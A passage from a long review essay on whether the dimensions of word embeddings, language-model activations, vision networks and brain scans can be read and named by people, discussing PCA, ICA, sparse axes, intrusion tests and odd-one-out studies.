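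A shared subspace may not help someone who judges one axis at a time. A component halfway between potency and activity may have no obvious name, even though both of the directions it mixes do. If three people then failed to agree on what it means, their disagreement would reflect where PCA happened to put the axis.

### Moving a word along one axis moves it along others

When axes overlap, moving a word's vector along one also changes its score on the other. A move of distance *d* along the first axis changes the score on the second by *d* times the cosine between them. With a cosine of 0.3, a shift of 1 towards "beautiful" brings a shift of 0.3 towards "kind". This change in scores follows from geometry, and both studies tested whether the model's answers would change accordingly.

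Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's entry in the embedding matrix by 35% of its length, for example "winter" towards "beautiful". They then asked the model whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". The effect on the answers grew in proportion to the cosine between the axis they shifted the word along and the axis they asked about. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points.

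In the later study, Kozlowski and Boutyline added the axis vector at a middle layer, and only at the positions of the word the model was rating, to avoid directly raising the probability of an answer. The spillover was again proportional to the cosine. It was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effect on the target scale was also about ten times smaller. Steering seems to have less effect on the larger model in general, so the smaller spillover isn't evidence that its axes are more independent.

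Everyone can therefore accept an axis's name even if the axis mixes the named property with others. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that this overlap is part of the meaning, since people's associations overlap too. The whitening results support their argument, subject to the reservation about noise.

### Thirty-two scales in thousands of dimensions

The main limitation of both studies is that the researchers took the scales from human surveys. Thirty-two axes can span at most 1% of the 3,072 dimensions in the small Llama model's hidden vectors and 0.4% of the 8,192 in the large one's. When three components hold 70% of the variance in the 32 scores, they may hold only a small share of the variance in the full vectors, which neither study measures.

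The choice of words and scales also favours the familiar factors. Psychologists selected most of them in the 1950s, with scales meant to cover the semantic space they knew and words that varied widely on other psychological inventories. Kozlowski and colleagues left out some scales, such as liberal–conservative, because the variance was too high for robust estimates. If that variance came from differences between raters, leaving those scales out removed axes on which people disagree.

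The two studies establish that when people's ratings on a set of scales have a simple structure, language models reproduce much of it. They leave open whether starting from the model's own directions of greatest variance would lead to the same scales.

### Starting from emotions instead of scales

Several studies from 2026 come a little closer to that test. They choose a set of emotions, compute one vector for each and find the directions along which these vectors differ most. Only then do they compare these directions with ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), which resemble evaluation and activity.

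Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did the same with two small open models. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used texts that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions. They asked the model itself to rate each emotion's valence and arousal, whereas the other two studies used human ratings. The correlations with valence and arousal were as follows.

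| Study | Model | Valence, 1st component | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 (2nd component) |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.17 or 0.45 (2nd component) |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.21 or 0.41 (2nd component) |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.54 (best single component) |

The figures for the two small open models and the 0.89 for Llama come from the best layer, so they overstate the match somewhat. Still, the match is stronger for valence than for arousal in every row, and arousal is also less stable. The two arousal figures for each small model differ only in which of the two models wrote the stories. Both models gave the higher value with Gemma's stories, so the second component depends heavily on the texts used.

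Images give similar results. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and generated pictures. The first component matched valence fairly consistently, but how well the second matched arousal depended on the source. Changing the source altered the relations between the emotions more than changing the model did. The first two components held 55 to 75% of the variance, but six vectors span only five dimensions once their average is subtracted, so two components would hold 40% even if the emotions were spread out evenly.

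Valence doesn't always remain the direction of greatest variance, either. In Gemma-4-E4B, its correlation with the first component peaked at layer 13 or 16, depending on the stories. With the Apertus stories, it had dropped almost to zero by layer 18, where something else varied more. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors between layers and found no such break, which suggests that the model still separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions there. An annotator shown only the first component would see a clear meaning at one layer and perhaps none a few layers later, even though the content of the vectors had changed little.

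Sun and colleagues raised the correlation with the model's own arousal ratings from 0.54 to 0.87 by combining several components. Fitting the components to human ratings instead gave 0.95. Both fits use only 27 emotions, so these correlations are probably too high. They also applied the axes fitted to the model's ratings to 44,728 single words that people had rated. The best correlations with those human ratings were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Some of the drop may be because a single word gives little indication of how intense a situation is.

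Before looking for components in the Claude study, Sofroniew and colleagues took emotionally neutral texts, found the leading components of the model's activations on them, and removed these from the emotion vectors as possible confounds. The removed components accounted for half the variance in those activations. Van der Ben and colleagues and Xing and colleagues did the same. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without this step. Still, "the first component is valence" describes only the differences between emotions, and the directions in which activations on ordinary text vary most may have nothing to do with emotion.

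### What leads when nobody chooses the words

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) applied PCA to whole vocabularies of 2010s word vectors, including word2vec and GloVe. The first two components largely tracked how often each word occurs. They then subtracted the average vector and deleted the top three components from word2vec and the top two from GloVe. This helped, as in the SVD experiments that Jurafsky mentions. The match with human ratings of word similarity improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

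The gain is modest, but the lack of any loss shows that two or three directions of greatest variance contributed nothing that people needed for judging similarity. This doesn't contradict the harm that Kozlowski and colleagues saw from whitening, because deleting a few leading directions preserves the proportions among the rest, whereas whitening changes all of them.

A frequency axis might even be legible. People can tell common words from rare ones, so several annotators might well agree on how to describe its two ends. But they would be describing how often people use the words, not what they mean, and a high score on a legibility test doesn't distinguish between the two.

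The task a network learns also affects which property matches the direction of greatest variance. Musil compared Czech word vectors from translation networks, word2vec and a network that judged whether film reviews were positive. In one translation network's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, the first component separated verbs from nouns. In the film-review network, the first component ran from words like "stupidity" to words like "magnificent", and the second ran from bland words to intense ones. In word2vec, the first two components had no visible relation to parts of speech, which showed up only in the third to fifth. A simple classifier could still identify a word's part of speech from its word2vec vector 95% of the time, about as often as from the translation vectors.

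The film-review network comes close to reproducing two of the human factors, but it was trained on film ratings, which required it to represent evaluation. There is no similar reason to expect evaluation to be the direction of greatest variance across all text in general-purpose language models.

### Rogue and outlier dimensions

A network's own coordinates can also dominate a representation without corresponding to any shared meaning. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five of 768 coordinates largely determined the cosine between any two words in the later layers of the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They called these coordinates "rogue dimensions". One coordinate in XLNet's last layer averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors with only that coordinate in common would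 have a cosine of about 0.99.

When Timkey and van Schijndel removed that single coordinate, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. The rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero barely changed the models' predictions. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in almost every layer.

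Those results date from 2021. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight newer models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They looked for coordinates of the last layer whose values are extreme for at least half of all inputs, and found between 4 and 38 per model, out of several thousand. In most of these models, the outliers matter for next-word prediction. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2% in the Qwen model and from 52.1 to 41.0% in OLMo 2, while removing the same number of random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the OPT and Gemma models, however, removing the outliers made little difference.

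Outlier dimensions usually favour frequent words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only these dimensions, several of the models mostly predicted punctuation and words such as "the", "a" and "in". This role is clear and useful, but the usual way of labelling an axis would probably miss it. An annotator looks for what the inputs with high values have in common. If a coordinate is extreme for most inputs, they needn't have anything in common, and the pattern appears only in what the model predicts next. So when people can't name a dominant dimension, the reason may be that its role lies in the output. Macocco and colleagues had to intervene on the model to find that role.

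### Important in text, unimportant to people

Some axes carry meaning, but not the meaning people rely on when they compare things. In *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) used 365 people's ratings of how similar pairs of words were in eight categories, such as birds, furniture and professions. For each category, they searched for the subset of GloVe's 300 coordinates that best reproduced the ratings, then tested that subset on words they had left out of the search.

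The subsets contained roughly 20 to 40% of the coordinates and predicted the held-out ratings better than the full vectors in all eight categories, though the gain for fruit could have been due to chance. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for furniture and from 0.20 to 0.37 for birds. A large part of each vector therefore made it harder to predict how people compare items.

No coordinate survived in more than six of the eight categories, and 220 of the 300 survived in three or fewer. Flechas Manrique and colleagues conclude that there is no core set of features. This is weaker evidence against shared axes than it sounds, because the overlap is close to chance. Random subsets of the average sizes they report would leave about 235 coordinates in three or fewer categories. GloVe's coordinates are also largely arbitrary, so a direction that matters in every category could be spread over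 all 300 of them, and a search that keeps or drops whole coordinates couldn't find it.

The comparison of leading components avoids part of this problem. Among vehicles, the first component of the full vectors was associated with words like "drive", "driver" and "driven", which occur much more with some vehicles than with others. After pruning, the first component was associated with an entirely different set of words. With about twenty vehicles and thousands of candidate words, some of these associations will be accidental. But the proposed explanation is plausible: writers often mention who drives what, and people pay little attention to it when comparing two vehicles. An annotator could probably still name the driving axis, since everyone knows that people drive cars.

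## Can people see structure in the lower-ranked directions?

Lower-ranked principal components are usually harder to name. In their paper on factorizing similarities, Mahner and colleagues write that axes from PCA and related methods are often hard to interpret "beyond the first few dimensions". But someone who can't name a component might still notice that the inputs at one end of it resemble each other. The most direct test used responses from a human brain instead of a neural network.

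### A hundred components of one brain

*Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations* (Han, Gauthaman and Bonner, 2025) uses functional MRI scans of one person who had looked at thousands of photographs of natural scenes. The scans give a number for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, so the response to a photograph is a long vector, much like an embedding. Han and colleagues averaged the responses over three viewings and applied PCA to those from the midventral stream, part of the visual system.

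For each component tested, the researchers took one group of photographs from one end of the axis and a second group at random. Online participants saw the two groups as grids and chose the one whose photographs were more alike. Someone who saw no difference would be right half the time.

Eighty people judged 20 components spread between ranks 1 and 96, and 74 people judged 20 others between ranks 5 and 100. They did better than chance on 18 of the 40 components. The statistical correction limits the expected share of false positives among above-chance results to 5%, so perhaps one of the 18 is a false positive. The 18 were spread over the whole range of ranks, although the variance each component explains falls by orders of magnitude over that range.

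Participants picked out the photographs from the end of component 6, which all show human or animal faces. They also reliably picked out those from the end of component 90, even though these are a mixture of categories with no apparent organizing principle.

Some photographs may produce strong responses in general and so end up at the extremes of many components. Participants might then be noticing something that has little to do with component 90. To check this, Han and colleagues compared the distances between photographs in a chosen group with those in a random group, separately for each component. The chosen groups were tightest along their own component. This result is partly built into how the groups were chosen, but it makes it less likely that participants were relying on a more obvious component.

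Accuracy can also be significantly above chance when most people don't see the structure. If one person in four sees what the photographs share and the rest guess, 62.5% of the answers will be right on average. With 80 people answering once each, that is more than two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The score could be the same if everyone had only a slight hunch.

The other 22 components are harder to interpret. PCA sorts all the variance in the scans, including measurement noise, and noise makes up a larger share at lower ranks. Some of the 22 may be mostly noise, while others may hold structure that the experiment was too small to detect or that people can't see.

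A later conference abstract, *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information* (Han and Bonner, 2026), extends the result a little. In its experiment, 80 participants saw a reference photograph and chose which of two groups resembled it more. The effect was just as strong for ranks 10 to 100 as for ranks 1 to 10. Participants also saw photographs from ranks 100 to 1,000, but the abstract gives no result for those ranks. The 2025 version also had 80 participants, but they saw no reference photograph. Unless these were two separate experiments with the same number of people, the two abstracts partly report the same evidence.

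### Seeing a likeness and naming it

Participants in these experiments never had to explain what the photographs had in common. People often recognise a likeness, such as one between family members, before they can describe it. Two participants might also choose the right group for different reasons, one because its photographs share a colour and the other because they share a layout, and both answers would count as correct.

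Above-chance coherence alone therefore doesn't make an axis legible, but it does rule out the possibility that people can't name the axis because it has no structure they can see.

Han and colleagues themselves described component 90 as having no apparent principle. A group of participants might have found one, so the study didn't show that people can't name the component. In a better comparison, some participants would label every component and others would judge how coherent each one is. If the labels became inconsistent at ranks where people still judged the components coherent, we would know that people can see more axes than they can name.

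An intermediate ability is using an axis without being told its name. In 2020, Hebart and colleagues derived dimensions from people's judgements of which objects are alike. They then asked participants to rate objects on these dimensions, explaining each one only with pictures that had high and low values on it. According to Riesenhuber's commentary *How the mind sees the world* (2020), the ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of the objects. Most of these dimensions were easy to name, so the participants may have silently named them. But the same task could be used to test component 90. If people could place new photographs on it consistently, they would share an understanding of the axis even if they had no word for it.

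### Do different brains share the lower ranks?

Since Han and colleagues scanned only one person, component 90 could be a peculiarity of that person's brain. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for shared dimensions among several people from the same scanning project. Their method generalises PCA to two brains:

1. Take two people's responses to the same photographs. Find pairs of directions, one in each brain, along which the responses rise and fall together.
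2. Rank the pairs by how much variance they share.
3. Measure how far the responses still vary together on photographs that played no part in the first step. Noise averages out to zero here, because it doesn't carry over to new photographs.
4. Compare the result with how far each person's responses vary together with that same person's responses on another viewing.

The last step gives a correlation for each rank *k*:

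r_k = Σ_k(X,Y) / √(Σ_k(X,X) × Σ_k(Y,Y))

Here Σ_k(X,Y) is the variance that persons X and Y share at rank *k*, and the other two terms are the variance that repeats reliably in each person's own responses. A value of 1 means the two people share all their reliable variance at that rank.

Gauthaman and colleagues found reliable variance over almost four orders of magnitude of ranks within one person. Between people, they found it over slightly more than two, which extends past rank 100. They attribute the shorter range to limited data, since only 766 photographs were seen at least twice by every participant.

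In both cases the variance followed a power law, falling roughly in proportion to *k*^−1.6 within a person and *k*^−1.5 between people. If a law with the exponent −1.6 continued indefinitely, the first three components would hold about 66% of the variance, ranks 4 to 10 about 16%, ranks 11 to 100 about 13% and all later ranks about 5%. These shares are approximate because the exponent depends on how one estimates the variance, but they illustrate how three components can dominate the total, much as the three factors of word ratings do, while many others carry reliable information. A power law also has no natural cut-off, so the representation does not stop at any particular rank.

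The number of shared dimensions that researchers find depends heavily on how they line up two people's brains. When Gauthaman and colleagues matched them by anatomy alone, they detected shared variance in only about the first ten dimensions, which might well have suggested that people differ on the rest. After they rotated one person's responses to fit the other's, they detected shared variance in the rest too. Residual streams from different training runs also match much better after a rotation.

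This evidence has limits. Gauthaman and colleagues averaged over bins of neighbouring ranks because single components at high ranks are too noisy to detect, so some dimensions in a bin may not be shared. The part of the variance specific to one person also grows gradually with rank. And two brains can respond alike to a photograph without either person noticing the property responsible. Han and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that people do notice, but only up to rank 100.

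In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs and training data. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten dimensions, those it shared most with other networks, with little effect on its similarity to the human brain. This seems at first to conflict with the findings above.

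That may be partly due to how similarity was measured. Gauthaman and colleagues tested a standard version of representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by how similar each one finds every pair of inputs. The analysis was sensitive to only a handful of leading dimensions and couldn't distinguish a low-dimensional representation from a high-dimensional one. If Chen and Bonner's measure also depends mostly on a few dimensions, removing the others would barely change the similarity score.

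### The dimensions of a vision network

No one seems to have published a version of Han and colleagues' test for an artificial network. It should be easier to run than the original. An image classifier responds identically each time it sees the same picture, so researchers could look at component 900 without separating it from scanner noise.

The closest evidence comes from a study in which people interpreted every dimension of a different kind of decomposition. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) started from 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out.

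They then simulated 20 million such choices with VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, on 24,102 pictures of the same objects. The network's second-to-last layer represents each picture as 4,096 numbers. For each set of three pictures, they computed the dot product of each pair and grouped the pair with the highest value. If a dog and a cow score 8, the dog and a car 3, and the cow and the car 2, the car is the odd one out.

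Next, they fitted one embedding to the human choices and another to the network's. Each started with 150 dimensions, and the fitting procedure removed those that applied to hardly any object. The remaining 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network accounted for 83% and 84% of the variance in similarity between pictures, respectively.

Twelve participants gave each network dimension up to five labels. Two experts also classified the dimensions of both embeddings as visual, semantic, a mixture of the two or unclear. They worked in the same laboratory but didn't know which dimensions came from people. They classified five of the 68 human dimensions (7.35%) and six of the 70 network dimensions (8.57%) as unclear.

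The experts also judged whether each dimension reflected one concept, several, or nothing they could interpret. The uninterpretable dimensions accounted for 3.83% of the human embedding and 8.02% of the network's. Mahner and colleagues call these shares of variance, but they calculated them by summing each dimension's values over all pictures, so they aren't variances in the PCA sense.

On these figures, people could make sense of more than 90% of the network's dimensions, including ones that matter for few objects. The agreement behind the figures is harder to assess. The experts gave the same answer 82% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second, and a third rater settled the rest. If both experts had used the most common of the three answers to the second question 90% of the time and split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be 0.815 and kappa only 0.46. Two people can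 also agree that a dimension is semantic while one thinks it stands for food and the other for kitchens. (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) has since collected similar ratings of 1,059 dimensions from a larger group.)

### Why this differs from reading principal components

The 90% is not comparable to Han and colleagues' 18 out of 40 because the two studies examined different kinds of axes.

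An object can have a positive value on one principal component and a negative value on another, and the two can cancel out when we compare it with other objects. The positive and negative ends of a component may also each need a meaning. Mahner and colleagues allowed only zero and positive values, so a property is either absent from an object or present to some degree. They also favoured solutions in which most values are zero, reasoning that a real object has only a few notable properties.

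These two constraints help to fix the orientation that dot products leave open. Take the vectors a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3) again. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes one coordinate negative, which the first constraint forbids. Rotating them by about 18 degrees gives (3.16, 0) and (1.90, 2.53). The dot product is still 6, but one value is now zero and the sum of all four has fallen from 8 to 7.6. A preference for sparse solutions therefore selects this version over the original. (The actual method expresses the preference as a probability distribution over the values.)

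The procedure doesn't rank the dimensions by variance or make them perpendicular. The 70 dimensions also omit any property of the 4,096 numbers that never changes which picture is the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues therefore measured how well people can read axes selected partly for readability, whereas Han and colleagues used axes determined by variance alone.

Even so, the constraints don't guarantee readable dimensions. Mahner and colleagues tested five networks under the same constraints, and each had fewer interpretable dimensions than people did. The failure was clearer in *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* (2024), where a similar analysis of wood samples produced nine dimensions, most of which made more sense as mixtures of several intuitive properties. The suggested reason is that the samples were too similar. Pieces of wood differ mainly by degree, whereas in a varied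 collection of objects, most have a value near zero for any given property and a few have a high one, which makes the property easy to isolate.

Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, applied PCA to a 66-dimensional version of the human embedding, which they describe as interpretable. The variance again followed a power law over all 66 components. They also found that the embedding shares more dimensions with later stages of processing in the visual cortex than with early ones.

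The same judgements can therefore look like several dozen readable properties or like a few dominant components with a long tail. An unreadable component in the tail might be a mixture of readable properties, such as some "red" minus some "food-related". We don't know how often this is the explanation, because Gauthaman and Bonner didn't show their components to anyone. But because it is possible, a component's low rank and obscure meaning aren't good evidence that it contains nothing people share.

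### Same label, different dimension

A readable dimension in the network can also differ from the human dimension that most resembles it. Mahner and colleagues first tested the labels in several ways, such as generating new pictures to produce high values on a dimension and altering the colour, shape or background of existing ones. The results largely fitted the labels.

They then paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated best with it. The correlation reached 0.80 for a few pairs and declined gradually across the rest. Even closely correlated pairs differed on some pictures. The human animal dimension was consistently high for animals, while its network counterpart was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Someone who saw only the top pictures would probably call both dimensions "animals".

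The overlap between people and the network extended beyond a few well-matched dimensions. When Mahner and colleagues added the network's dimensions one at a time, starting with the best match, they needed 40 to capture 95% of the variance in representational similarity with people. The 95% must be relative to what the full set achieves, because all 70 dimensions gave a correlation of only 0.55 with the human similarities, or about 30% of their variance. Forty is far more than the ten in Chen and Bonner's study, but that study compared networks with brain scans and chose its dimensions differently.

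### A few dimensions per object, dozens per set

Hebart and colleagues' study of objects offers a way to reconcile Mathew and colleagues' two or three dimensions per word with dozens of readable dimensions overall. It used an earlier version of the odd-one-out method, with 1.46 million judgements from around 5,000 people. These judgements covered only 0.14% of the possible sets of three objects, but the model built from them predicted new choices almost as well as the consistency of people's answers allows. The final model had 49 dimensions, and participants labelled most of them easily and consistently.

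Riesenhuber reports that six to eleven of the 49 dimensions, chosen separately for each object, were enough to reach 95 to 99% of the model's performance. If the average object needs eight, the average dimension matters for 16% of the 1,854 objects, or about 300.

Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025), in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, found the same pattern for materials such as wool, granite and smoke. They derived 36 dimensions from 1.87 million judgements of 600 photographs. They then set each photograph's smallest remaining value to zero, checked how well the model still predicted people's choices, and repeated this until one dimension was left. Keeping five to nine dimensions per photograph preserved 95 to 99% of the model's performance, and the dimensions kept differed between photographs. Smoke was mainly cloudy, bulbous, white and grainy, while jade was mineral,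 green and gemstone-like.

These low numbers depend on the choice of axes. Both methods penalise non-zero values, so they favour descriptions that use few dimensions per item. A random rotation of the 49 dimensions would leave the similarities unchanged but give almost every object a sizeable value on almost every axis. It is still informative that a sparse description predicts people's choices so well, because there was no guarantee that one would.

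The number of dimensions found depends partly on how many judgements researchers collect. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, estimated from subsets of the original judgements that the number would grow with more data and level off at around 67 or 68. With about 4.7 million judgements, the same method gave 66 dimensions instead of 49. The type of data matters even more. When Mahner and colleagues applied their 2026 method to behaviour, brain recordings, word associations and a neural network, the best number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 268.

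Like the three factors of word ratings, these dimensions describe judgements pooled across people. In the materials study, a perfect model of the average person could have predicted only 74% of individual answers, compared with 50% by guessing. The remaining disagreement could be noise, or people might give different weights to the same properties.

People also agree only partly on what to call the dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues asked 20 observers to label each material dimension. The three most common labels accounted for 81% of responses on average, but only 15% for at least one dimension. If three labels split that 81% equally, two random responses would match only about 22% of the time. They would match more often if one label dominated or if some labels meant much the same thing. Schmidt and colleagues warn against treating the most common labels as a perfect summary, because words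 probably miss some nuances of a dimension.

With those reservations, each item can clearly have few dimensions even when the whole set has many. Hebart and colleagues' six to eleven dimensions per item is more than two or three, but they counted the dimensions needed to predict nearly all of the model's choices, including those decided by a minor property. People describing a word might mention only the two or three most prominent dimensions.

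In Mathew and colleagues' survey, two legible dimensions per word could therefore add up to dozens. Suppose each of the 100 words had two, drawn at random from 49 equally likely dimensions. We would expect about 48 of the 49 to be legible for at least one word. Real dimensions are not equally common. In the materials study, for example, almost every photograph had some value on "mineral", but only a few had any on "turquoise". We would therefore expect fewer than 48 across 100 words, though probably still many more than two.

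## Does choosing different axes make more of them legible?

A representation can contain readable properties even when its individual axes are unreadable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a toy example. In the original coordinates of a small network's hidden layer, two of the network's inputs did not seem to be represented separately. After a change of axes, the first hidden dimension equaled the first input and the second equaled the second input, so the apparent lack of separation came entirely from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

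To find out whether the unreadable axes of real embeddings are mixtures of readable ones, researchers need a test that works on axes nobody has named.

### The intrusion test

The usual test of legibility is the intrusion test, in which a judge looks for the one word of five that doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models (programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes). In the version Faruqui and colleagues used, four of the words are those that score highest on the axis. The intruder ranks in the bottom half on that axis but in the top 10% on some other axis. The judge sees all five in random order.

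One of their items was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity". The judge doesn't have to label what the other four words share, and the researcher doesn't have to decide whether two labels mean the same thing. This is useful here because it isn't obvious what to call an axis that combines the sea and industry.

As in Han and colleagues' experiments with photographs, a correct answer doesn't show which similarity the judge noticed. "Identity" is a noun and the other four words can all be adjectives, so a judge might pick it out by grammar alone. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) adds that the test is expensive and gives only a yes-or-no result for each axis. Using several items per axis would show how legible each one is, but would cost even more.

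### Sparse axes for words

All three judges in Faruqui and colleagues' study found the intruder more often with sparse vectors (71, 70 and 72%) than with dense ones (61, 53 and 56%). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.40 to 0.45, which the paper describes as a change from "fair" to "moderate". These labels come from a conventional scale with a boundary just above 0.40, so they make the change sound larger than it was.

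The choice of axes may also have favoured the sparse vectors, if high-variance axes are easier to interpret. For each of four sets of word vectors, Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 axes with the highest variance. The dense sets had between 48 and 300 axes and the sparse ones between 500 and 3,000, so judges saw 8 to 52% of the dense axes but at most 5% of the sparse ones.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, sampled 300 axes from each sparse set at random instead. They compared the original vectors and Faruqui and colleagues' method with a new one, also called SPINE. It uses a small network that turns each vector of 300 numbers into 1,000 values between 0 and 1, then tries to rebuild the original vector from them. Training penalises three things:

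- errors in the rebuilt vector;
- any axis whose average value over all words exceeds 0.15;
- values between 0 and 1, through the term *z*(1 − *z*), which is 0 when *z* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *z* = 0.5.

Without the third penalty, an axis could satisfy the second by giving every word a value of 0.15.

Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The kappas below are calculated from the published rates at which two or three workers agreed, with chance agreement set at 20%.

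| Axes | Intruder found | All three workers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 23% | 22% | 0.25 |
| GloVe, Faruqui and colleagues' method | 28% | 21% | 0.23 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68% | 47% | 0.49 |
| word2vec, original | 26% | 18% | 0.22 |
| word2vec, Faruqui and colleagues' method | 42% | 28% | 0.31 |
| word2vec, SPINE | 75% | 48% | 0.53 |
| Guessing | 20% | 4% | 0 |

Sparse, non-negative axes can apparently still be nearly unreadable. On GloVe, the older method scored 28%, which is not clearly better than the original coordinates' 23%. SPINE did far better, but the comparison is somewhat unequal. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE using an automatic measure of how coherent the top words are, but ran the older method with its recommended settings and 1,000 axes instead of 3,000.

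On the original coordinates, workers barely beat guessing at finding the intruder, yet all three chose the same word about five times as often as chance predicts. Some of this agreement could come from habits such as clicking the first word. But it also seems likely that workers often saw the same word as the odd one out, and that it wasn't the intruder.

### A harder test for SPINE

Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, tested SPINE again alongside their own method, SINr. SINr starts from a network of words rather than from dense vectors. Each word is a node, and links record how often two words occur together. An algorithm finds communities, which are groups of words with many links among themselves. Each community becomes an axis, and a word's value on it reflects how strongly the word connects to that community. Most words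 have links to only some communities, so the vectors are sparse from the start.

The researchers trained both methods on French news and gave 19 master's students items with three top words and an intruder. Unlike Subramanian and colleagues' workers, the students could mark two words if they were unsure, or say that all the words fitted together. They confidently identified the intruder in 36% of answers for SPINE and 35% for SINr. Including answers that marked both the intruder and another word raises these figures to 56% and 60%. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.26 for SPINE and 0.21 for SINr.

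When the students chose a single word, they were right 72% of the time for SPINE and 74% for SINr, so the drop from SPINE's earlier 68 to 75% doesn't mean that its axes had become half as readable. The vocabulary was also much larger, at 323,000 words instead of 15,000, so more obscure words could reach the top of an axis. Still, the students were confident about only half of the items, which a forced choice would have hidden.

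### Turning the axes without losing anything

SPINE and the method of Faruqui and colleagues change the information in the vectors as well as the axes, because neither rebuilds the original vectors perfectly. Independent component analysis (ICA) gives a cleaner comparison. It whitens the vectors using PCA, then rotates the axes. Both steps are reversible if ICA keeps all the components, so the new vectors contain the same information as the old ones.

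The rotation makes the distribution of values along each axis as far from a bell curve as possible. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so moving away from a bell curve should undo the mixing.

Suppose one word in ten is about cars and, independently, one in ten is about Italy. Car words score 3 on the car axis and all other words score −1/3, and the Italian axis is scored the same way. Each axis then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Every other axis in the same plane, including the two diagonals, has the same mean and variance, so PCA cannot distinguish between them. The axes do differ in excess kurtosis, a measure of how prone a distribution is to rare extreme values, which is 0 for a bell curve. It is 5.1 on the car and Italian axes but only 2.6 on the diagonals. An ICA rotation that maximises excess kurtosis therefore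 produces one axis for cars and one for Italy.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found something similar in 300-dimensional word vectors in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*. The word "ferrari" had high values on an axis whose top words included "cars", and on another headed by "italian". Whitening gives all ICA axes equal variance, so any list of the "top two or three" has to rank them by something else.

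Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, ran the intrusion test with people. They computed 512 ICA components from 512-dimensional word2vec vectors and tested both ends of every axis, giving 1,024 items per set of axes. Three annotators correctly identified the intruder in 42% of their answers for the ICA axes and 31% for the original ones. All three found it on 19% of the ICA items and 9% of the original ones.

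These figures understate how readable the better end of an ICA axis is. About 360 of the components had their strongest words mostly at one end, and Musil and Mareček suspect that only those ends are readable. If annotators guessed on all the other ends, they would need about 80% accuracy on those 360 to average 42% overall.

If people always find the intruder at a readable end and guess at the others, the results imply about 140 readable ends for the original axes and 275 for ICA. These counts are rough equivalents, because real ends vary in how readable they are. But the count roughly doubled while the information stayed the same, which is good evidence that the choice of axes caused some of the illegibility.

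With GPT-3.5 as the judge, PCA axes scored slightly below the original coordinates (27% against 28%), while ICA axes scored 46%. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA puts as much information as possible into its first components and leaves most of the others as noise.

Some of the ICA axes are very narrow. One stands for the surnames of famous people called David, another for basketball scores, and another for percentages. People can recognise such an axis, but it carries little information about most words.

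### Do the new axes recur?

An axis that appears in only one set of vectors could be an accident. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to vectors for seven languages and matched the resulting axes by correlation. They found corresponding axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. They also found similar axes in BERT and in five image networks. PCA axes matched much less well.

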